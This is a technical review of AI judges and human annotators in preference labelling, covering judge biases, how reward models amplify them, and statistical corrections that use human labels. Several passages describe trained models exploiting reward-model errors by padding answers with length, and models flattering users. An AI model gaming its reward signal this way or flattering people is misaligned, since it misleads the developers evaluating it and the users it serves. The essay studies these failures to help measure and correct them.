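Weighting helps most when some judges are useless. Ahn expanded panels of five or seven judges with up to eight more that gave random scores. On samples of 50 summaries, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. These methods were built to handle crowdworkers who click at random, and they can also handle AI judges that score at random. But the errors in random scores are independent, so this test doesn't show that AGORA can handle errors that judges share. Ahn leaves dependence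 between judges for later work.

CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, is meant to handle biases that judges share. It separates the effect of quality on the scores from other influences that affect several judges at once. In Ahn's tests, it beat the plain average by 0.023 for summaries, 0.016 for conversations and 0.002 for translations, but did slightly worse than the average on samples of 50 conversations. It generally did no better than GLAD, which ignores shared bias. However, this is only one comparison, and Ahn, who was proposing a rival method, ran CARE with its default settings.

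### Which verdicts to trust

Another approach keeps the majority vote and estimates which verdicts are likely to be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) calculate a risk score for each item without using human labels. The score is based on how undecided the panel is, how poorly the other judges' responses predict each judge's own, and how much the verdict changes when the answers are reordered or the rubric is reworded.

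The table shows the share of wrong majority verdicts among all test items, then among the half that looked safest by two methods.

| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Safest half by size of majority | Safest half by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
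| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

The risk score helps by identifying risky items to send to people. It changes no verdicts, so it doesn't improve on the majority vote itself. Across the five benchmarks and five ways of combining votes, keeping the safest 80% of verdicts raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average, and keeping the safest half raised it by 12.2 points.

Some of the improvement over counting votes comes from using the judges' probabilities. On HaluEval, a simple measure based on the panel's average probability had an error rate of 8.1% in the safest half, close to the full score's 7.9%. The last two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are less certain. On Chatbot Arena, the reference labels are visitors' preferences, so some of the "errors" may be differences of taste.

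Even unanimous verdicts can be risky. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose the answer that the human voter had rejected, but their preference was extremely sensitive to the order of the answers. Counting votes would have ranked this verdict among the safest. But the risk score may also be low if every judge confidently prefers the wrong answer in either order. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee correctness when judges share biases.

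### What a developer can keep

Error tables and reliability weights can describe individual AI judges without any changes. In one respect they suit AI judges better than people, because each crowdworker usually labels only part of a dataset, while a developer can afford to have every AI judge label all of it. In Ahn's tests, the weights that AGORA learned without human labels correlated fairly well (0.65 to 0.82) with the judges' agreement with people. A developer could use these weights to decide which judges to examine first.

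Methods that infer confidence from agreement need correcting for mistakes that AI judges share. The probabilities from the Dawid-Skene model need this correction, as does any margin of error that counts ten judges as ten independent measurements. A developer can count several versions of one model as a single vote and replace the actual number of judges with the effective number of independent judges. Calculating that number requires knowing when the judges are wrong, so Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

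The methods fail when there is no single true label. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer the more detailed answer and three always prefer the shorter one. On pairs that differ this way, the Dawid-Skene model estimates that the seven are always right and the three always wrong. It then counts a vote from one of the three for the shorter answer as evidence for the more detailed one. The same would happen to an AI judge if a developer had deliberately given it a different constitution from the rest of the panel.

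These methods also fail when every judge has the same bias. If all the judges add half a point for length, their scores are the same as if longer answers really were half a point better. No method that uses only the judges' scores can tell these two cases apart without a further assumption about what makes an answer good.

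## Which errors do AI judges share with people, and which are new?

AI judges, like people, favour long, confident and agreeable answers. They also have errors of their own, such as favouring text that resembles what they would write. Both findings are relevant to Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are more consistent but more biased. He expects human data to give a very reliable signal once cleaned, and warns that AI labels can have unintended, systematic effects on the trained model. The evidence supports his claim about noise better than his claim about bias.

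### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the preferred answer was also the longer one. The figure was 55.7% where paid annotators compared answers to general questions, 59.6% where votes on the technical site Stack Exchange decided the winner, and 63.1% in a synthetic dataset. For the synthetic dataset, a program had a model write a helpful and an unhelpful answer and recorded the helpful one as preferred, so no AI judge chose the winners.

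A comparison of people and AI judges is fairer when both choose between the same answers. They did in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator that lets researchers test training methods with AI labels in place of human ones. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the AI judges 64%. The rates are similar partly because the team had tuned the AI judges' prompts to imitate human raters, including their stylistic preferences.

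A longer answer often contains more useful information, so these percentages don't measure bias on their own. Another result from the same project gives more reason to suspect bias. Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and people then rated it slightly below a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on human labels. The team thinks the length limit is the likely reason. AI judges preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 61% of the time with the limit and 89% without it, though the two sets of judges differed slightly.

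AlpacaEval, a benchmark that grew out of this work, later added a length-controlled win rate, which works much like the length adjustment in Google's comparison of human and AI labels. This helps with evaluation, but it doesn't remove the preference for length from labels used in training.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate how many errors there really were.

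Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more confident. The error counts are better evidence, because crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

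Even when crowdworkers noticed a factual error, it had a limited effect on the score. In a separate part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors counted for much less. A refusal is easier to spot than a factual error, which takes work to check.

AI judges fall for tone too. The assertive rewrites by Tripathi and colleagues often won over judges from 2024 that compared answers in pairs.

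### Flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined Anthropic's human preference data on helpfulness. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices. With the other features held equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that agreed with the user. They were also more likely to choose a truthful answer.

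That analysis doesn't separate flattery from warranted agreement. If a user writes that chest pain is a reason to see a doctor, a good answer agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data, together with votes from Chatbot Arena and Meta's Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that parts of preference data can push models to agree, depending on the subject and on how the developer collected the labels.

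So human labels seem to reward flattery, but less than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. For AI judges, Tripathi and colleagues found that flattering rewrites worked about as well as assertive ones.

AI judges may have learned all three biases from people, because most of them are models that developers trained on human preferences. None of these studies tests that explanation, but a researcher could by giving a model the same comparisons before and after its preference training. If the model already favored longer answers before that training, it would have learned to do so from ordinary text.

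### Favouring familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that it may be part of a broader preference for text with low perplexity, which is text the judge can easily predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, but answers from another model with a similar style can have it too. This would explain why a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own.

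People may also like their own writing, but annotators seldom have to judge it. A developer can easily ask an AI judge to grade its own writing, and OpenAI's GDPval grader was less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models.

Using a judge from another developer is the obvious remedy, though it doesn't remove the errors that judges share.

Preference leakage, which Li and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, is harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains model X on answers written by GPT-4o and model Y on answers written by people, then has GPT-4o compare the two models. Model X has learned to write like GPT-4o, so it may win even if people would prefer Y's answers. GPT-4o wrote neither of the answers it is comparing, so a self-preference check that looks only at which model wrote each answer would find nothing wrong.

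AI judges can also give high scores to empty or formulaic answers that a person would reject at a glance.

### Language

Zhou and colleagues tested seven AI judges, including GPT-5.1, on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each judge had to choose the correct one of two answers. When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best on European languages, followed by Asian and then African ones. The gaps were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and economics.

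The team then paired an English answer with one in another language. They measured favouritism as a judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% when the Swahili answer is correct, it has a 20-point preference for English. Poor knowledge of Swahili alone wouldn't produce this gap, because every pair contains one answer in each language.

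Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, their preferences varied. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, which specialises in judging, almost always favoured the other language. To save money, the team showed GPT-5.1 these mixed pairs in only one order, so position bias may have affected its results.

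Perplexity explained only part of the preference for English answers over Chinese ones. For the judge M-Prometheus, the correlation between perplexity and its choices was between −0.3 and −0.4, so differences in perplexity account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. When the perplexity gap was the same, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

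Zhou and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show whether bilingual people would have a similar preference. But a developer can hire fluent annotators for each language, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Why bias matters more in training

Suppose an AI judge adds 0.2 points to an answer's score for every 100 extra words. If one model writes 200 words on average and another 250, the bias gives the second a 0.1-point advantage. That may put two models of similar quality in the wrong order, but the developer can correct the ranking once it finds the bias.

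In training, the model can gain a full point by adding 500 words to each answer, which is much easier than making the answers a point better. Reinforcement learning will therefore push the model towards longer answers, even if nobody intended that. The same happens with any feature that the judge overrates and the model can produce more of.

The data Singhal and colleagues studied show that a reward model can amplify a small length bias in annotators' labels. Annotators preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores of a reward model trained on their labels had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The model had low confidence on most pairs. When its confidence was high, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of the high-confidence cases it got wrong.

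Reinforcement learning with that reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. When the team compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. The remaining share was 27% for the synthetic dataset and 53% for Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer contained:

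reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 156 tokens gets 1. AI judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model about as often as they preferred models trained with a proper reward model:

| Dataset | Preferred to the starting model, learned reward | Preferred to the starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
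| General questions, human labels | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange, votes | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, synthetic labels | 63% | 64% |

The judges' preference for longer answers probably contributed to these results but can't fully explain them. When the team generated eight answers with the starting model and submitted the longest, the win rate was only 48% for general questions and 52% for conversations, although these answers were longer than those from the models trained on the length formula. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model seems to have made the trained models add useful detail instead of padding.

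### Removing the bias from labels

One remedy is to balance the training pairs so that the shorter answer wins as often as the longer one for every difference in length. On the Stack Exchange data, this stopped the reward model from favouring length. The resulting answers were shorter than the starting model's, and AI judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time.

The same remedy failed on the other two datasets. On general questions, the balanced reward model predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing. On the synthetic conversations, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Penalizing length in the reward often stopped the model from learning at all. Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, so the results may differ for current models.

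### The noise in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues wanted AI labels that would behave like human labels in training, but found that a single GPT-4 judge was too consistent. A judgment contradicted the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4. This supports Lambert's claim about noise, at least for models from 2023.

To imitate people, the team replaced the single judge with 13 combinations of model and prompt, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin tosses. If a judge prefers answer A 90% of the time, the flips reduce this to 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). The labels still favor the same answer, but each preference is half as far from an even split, so a developer needs roughly four times as many labels to detect it equally well.

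Models trained with human labels or noisy AI labels first improved, then got worse as reinforcement learning pushed the reward higher. This decline did not appear with the more consistent GPT-4 labels. The researchers suspect that variable labels produce a less accurate reward model, whose mistakes the language model then exploits.

If so, noise in the labels becomes consistent error during training. A reward model trained on a limited number of noisy labels makes particular mistakes, and repeats them every time it sees the same answer. The language model in training can exploit these mistakes as easily as a bias, but unlike a bias, they shrink as the developer adds labels.

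The missing decline under GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also scored the results. If the models had learned to exploit GPT-4's tastes, GPT-4 would have kept giving them high marks. The team did a better test by asking people to compare the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Labels used in training | Preferred by people |
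|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 AI judges, a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |

The noisy AI labels were useless here, although some of the 13 judges were also weaker models than GPT-4. Human labels did best despite being much noisier than GPT-4's, as Lambert's rule would predict if GPT-4 were more biased. But the 5-point gap is only about twice its standard error. The evaluators also came from the same group of crowdworkers who labelled the training data, so a model trained on their labels had learned their tastes, including any taste for length.

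### How biased was GPT-4?

AlpacaFarm also measures bias directly, by how often the majority of four AI judgments contradicted the majority of four human judgments. For one of the best GPT-4 prompts, this was 33%.

Much of GPT-4's 33% figure may be human noise. If each person independently had a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, that would reproduce the measured variability of 35%. Two separate panels of four such people, with ties broken at random, would then disagree on about 29% of pairs, which is only slightly below GPT-4's figure. This estimate is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but it suggests that GPT-4 was less biased relative to these crowdworkers than the raw figure implies.

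The measure also sets human bias to zero by definition. If people and GPT-4 both choose a worse answer because it is longer, they agree and the measure records no error, so it can't test whether human labels have little bias. The studies of length, tone and flattery can test this, and they found bias in all three. Lambert's rule is more defensible if "bias" means departing from what human raters prefer, but human labels can then hardly be biased.

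### When annotators and users disagree

Human preference also depends on how a researcher measures it. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked answers to the same question by their votes. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. They use "AI preference" to mean what the models changed when aiming for greater popularity, which isn't the same as a judge's verdict.

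The models added explicit reasoning, such as claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotional appeal and memorable phrasing were associated with more. A statistical model that learned what made the AI answers "popular" could not usefully rank the real ones (a correlation of −0.07).

The team also had AI judges rank real answers. The correlation between their rankings and votes was 0.18 for a Claude model, about zero for Llama, and slightly negative for DeepSeek and ChatGPT. But votes are a poor standard of quality because they depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how many people saw it. Comparing answers to the same question removes only some of these influences.

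In a separate test, 100 annotators from a university each judged the same 400 pairs of answers. In 134 pairs, one answer was real and the other came straight from a model asked to write for a given level of popularity. The majority thought the real answer looked more human in 93% of these pairs, but preferred the AI answer in 60.4% (95% interval 52% to 68%). The interval is wide because there were only 134 pairs. Adding annotators would not narrow it much, since having 100 people judge each pair already removes most of the noise from that pair's result.

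The annotators' preference for AI answers suggests that the models' style appeals to people comparing two answers side by side. People scrolling through a website may respond to something else. An AI judge that disagrees with votes may therefore still agree with annotators, and the developer has to decide which group the trained model should please. The researchers asked annotators on the same page which answer they would "like or endorse" and which looked human, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

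### Remedies

| Error | Found in people | Found in AI judges | Remedy | Does it work on recent models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring length | Yes | Yes | Balance training pairs by length, or adjust win rates | Unclear: balancing gave mixed results on a 2023 model |
| Favouring a confident tone | Yes | Yes | Check facts separately, and have AI judges score each answer alone | Scoring alone helped judges from 2024; unclear for newer ones |
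| Favouring flattery | Yes, but the effect is small and uneven | Yes | Test for flattery separately before release | Unclear |
| Favouring the first or second answer | Little | Yes, in most judges | Show both orders | Yes, but some close pairs become ties |
| Favouring one's own text | Seldom relevant, as annotators rarely judge their own answers | Yes | Use a judge from another developer | Unclear, since such judges still share errors |
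| Preference leakage | No close counterpart | Yes | Use unrelated models to write training data and judge the results | Unclear |
| Favouring a language | Not tested by Zhou and colleagues | Yes, in most judges tested | Measure accuracy with the correct answer in each language, and use fluent annotators | Unclear: the 2026 study measured the bias but tested no remedy |
| Rewarding empty or formulaic answers | No close counterpart | Yes | Include known bad answers when testing the judge | Unclear |

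## How should scarce human labels be combined with AI labels?

Human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as AI labels, so developers have to ration them, and one batch rarely works well for both training and measuring quality. In training, human labels seem to help most on pairs that reward models or AI judges get wrong. To measure quality, developers should have humans label a random sample, because checking only the hard cases would overestimate the judge's average error.

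### Choosing which training pairs people label

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a mixture of human and AI labels in *Hybrid Preferences*. Using MultiPref pairs that had both kinds of label, they trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be for any division of the pairs between people and AI, then searched for the division with the highest predicted performance. Reward models trained on that mixture did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The method needs both kinds of label for a starting set, so it can save money only on later data.

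The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a reward model's mistakes to decide what to label next. It repeated these steps for eight rounds:

1. Annotators check some pairs under a strict protocol, and their labels form a trusted set.
2. AI judges label other pairs, and the team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The team tests the reward model on the trusted set and looks for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
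4. AI judges label these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The number of new pairs depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. If p is 50% or less, the team retrieves eight similar pairs. If p is higher, the model predicted the choice correctly, and the team retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. For example, it retrieves four pairs when p is 60% and one when p is 95%.

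These rounds produced about a million pairs. The team then used AI judges and reward models to filter tens of millions more without human help. The team trained one of the reward models only on human-verified labels, so it could apply the annotators' standards to pairs they never saw. The team kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs collected.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the result averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The improvement did not come from quantity alone. In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave a reward model no better than the one the team started with.

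### What human checking added

The team tested the value of human checking in the first round only. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment varied what annotators had in front of them:

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
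| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs. Reward models trained on these sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could come from the pairs themselves. The results are good evidence for paying people who have clear guidelines and tools, but weak evidence that unaided people are better than AI judges.

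The "human" labels also involved AI, since annotators could consult leading language models as long as they made the final decision themselves. The team could not afford to run the newest reasoning models as judges at scale, so the advantage of human checking may be smaller with current judges.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are good, and an AI judge passes 60% of them. Human labels on a sample show that the judge passes 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. It therefore wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones, and

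pass rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.20 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 57%

This method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, treats the human label as the truth and assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. If a new model's bad answers are more persuasive, the judge might reject only 60% of them. It would pass 69% of all the answers, and correcting with the old error rates would still give 69%, although only 57% are good.

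The correction is also unstable when the error rates come from only a few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that use one pair of error rates for all answers. Estimating separate rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest.

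Some decisions, such as whether a model fails rarely enough to release, need a yes or no rather than an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test for these decisions. The test uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the AI judge's error rates and limits the risk of a false positive.

Correcting an AI judge for a known habit, such as favouring long answers, can make it less accurate if people share that habit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the human quality scores for SummEval's news summaries had a correlation of 0.79 with length. Correcting the judge for length lowered its score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. That test covered only 20 articles, but the same correction also did slight harm on a second dataset, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers and rewarded detail. The correction helped on a benchmark where the human labels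 did not favour length. Developers therefore need some human labels to find out whether people share a judge's habit before they correct for it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference in 2023. It doesn't model the judge's error rates at all, but measures how far the judge's average is from the human average:

estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on a few

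Suppose an AI judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 100 of them and pass 57, while the judge passes 60 of the same 100. People's pass rate is 3 points lower, so subtracting 3 points from the judge's 60% on the full set again gives an estimate of 57%.

Because people label the new model's answers, the method still works even if the judge is more easily fooled by this model than by earlier ones. But the answers people label have to be chosen at random. If people label only the answers the judge was unsure about, the gap between human and judge labels may be much larger on those answers than on average.

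The methods can differ in precision even when they give the same estimate. For the judge in this example, with 100 random human labels and a very large number of AI labels, the margins of error would be roughly:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.7 points |
| Error-rate correction, with rates estimated from the same 100 labels | ±9.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.4 points |
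| Prediction-powered inference, with the best weight on the judge | ±6.9 points |

The error-rate correction is no better here than counting the human labels. It is more useful when a developer already knows the judge's error rates from a larger set and has good reason to think they still apply.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge passed answers by tossing a coin, the margin for basic prediction-powered inference would grow to ±13.8 points, which is wider than the margin from human labels alone. Later versions, such as PPI++, avoid this by giving less weight to a judge that agrees poorly with people.

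### How many human labels can a judge save?

If r is the correlation between human and AI verdicts, and AI labels are unlimited, the best correction makes n human labels worth

n / (1 − r²)

In the example above, r² is 0.5, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels give as precise an estimate as 200 human labels alone. The judge agrees with people on 86% of answers but only halves the number of human labels needed.

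Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose that 90% of the model's answers are correct and the judge grades 90% of all the answers correctly. Even if the judge's mistakes follow the most favourable pattern, the squared correlation (r²) between its verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 180 human labels alone.

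The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. It may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example when the judge has a reference solution, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model.

### Calibrating a panel or choosing the best judges

A developer with several AI judges can use human labels to pick the most accurate judges, or to learn how much to trust the combined verdict of all of them. The second approach involves calibration, which adjusts probabilities so that, for example, verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

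In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with selections of the most accurate judges on four benchmarks. Li calibrated both with the same method on half the pairs, tested them on the other half, and measured the logarithmic loss that developers use to train reward models. On RewardBench 2, the full panel had a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. On JudgeBench, the losses were 0.016 and 0.019. The full panel also beat the best three and the best five on the other two benchmarks. The only exception was on LLMBar, where a selection of ten judges did about as well as the full panel.

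The theory behind this is sound. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the developer knows to reverse its verdicts. Li's method weights each judge by its reliability, as the Dawid-Skene model does, but estimates that reliability from human labels. If the developer knew every judge's reliability exactly, adding a judge could never make the best possible estimate worse.

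The experimental results are harder to believe. A loss of 0.016 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. The full panel was right on only 74% of JudgeBench pairs before calibration and on nearly 100% afterwards. Li reports that calibration rescaled the panel's confidence and left the order of its scores almost unchanged, so it shouldn't have fixed so many wrong verdicts.

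One likely explanation is that nearly all the test labels were coded the same way, for example with the correct answer always recorded as "1". A calibrated panel could then reach almost 100% accuracy by always predicting "1". If so, the low losses are weak evidence about which panel is better. Before calibration, the five most accurate judges were right more often than the full panel (79% against 74%). The advice to keep every judge needs a new test with balanced labels.

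Li also tried weighting human comparisons by signs of reliability, such as the annotator's proficiency in English, on six datasets of subjective preferences. Weighting made no meaningful difference on four datasets and made results worse on the other two.

### May a judge stand in for a person?

Developers may also want to know whether they can stop hiring annotators for a task. A judge's agreement with the majority doesn't settle this, because there is no accepted passing score and individual people also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each annotator in turn. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items, and the test has four steps:

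1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Test whether the judge does as well as the annotator, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

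Suppose an AI judge agrees with the other annotators better than one human annotator does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 15, and equally well on 65. The judge is then at least as good on 85% of items and the annotator on 80%. This 5-point lead is too small to rule out chance. With an allowance of 10 points, the developer only has to show that the judge is less than 10 points worse, which these results do. The verdict can therefore depend on the allowance the developer chooses.

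Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. That is a fairly lenient standard, since they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, the judge passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement with the judge included must stay below 0.66, and alpha above 0.34.

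Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt. With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). Some of that increase may be luck, because each judge had several chances. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of comparison is weak evidence about another.

Neither test can detect an error that judges share with annotators, such as favouring long answers, and a shared error may even help a judge pass.

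### When people disagree

All of these methods use human labels as the standard, but they define that standard differently:

| Method | What it assumes about human labels | What happens when people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Preferences | The benchmark used to compare reward models reflects the right preferences | The choice of labels follows the benchmark's preferences |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Annotators who follow the guidelines can identify the better answer | Filtering can remove minority preferences |
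| Error-rate correction | Every human label is correct | Human mistakes count as the judge's mistakes |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average human label is the quantity to estimate | The estimate reflects whichever people supplied the labels |
| Limit on label savings | Human labels show which answers are correct | "Accuracy" has no clear meaning for matters of taste |
| Panel calibration | Each pair has one correct answer | Probabilities may reflect divided opinion instead of doubt about the answer |
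| Alternative annotator tests | What annotators share is worth preserving | A judge can pass by matching the majority |

Correcting a good AI judge's results with human labels can make them worse. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and a perfect judge passes exactly those. If annotators mislabel 10% of answers at random, they will pass 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both the error-rate correction and prediction-powered inference will then lower the estimate from the true 90% to 82%. This is a serious risk when judges are more accurate than the annotators checking them, or when some annotators answer without a real preference.

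When people's tastes differ, a model's measured win rate depends on how the developer combines their labels. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 60% of people prefer model A's to model B's. If one random person labels each pair, model A wins 60% of the time. If three people label each pair and the majority decides, it wins 65% of the time, and with nine people it wins 73%. Prediction-powered inference can estimate any of these figures, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether to measure how many people prefer A or how often a majority of labelers does.

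For the replacement test, Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among annotators, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass overall while disagreeing with a smaller group. A developer can run the test separately for each group if the data include each annotator's group and at least three labels per item from every group.
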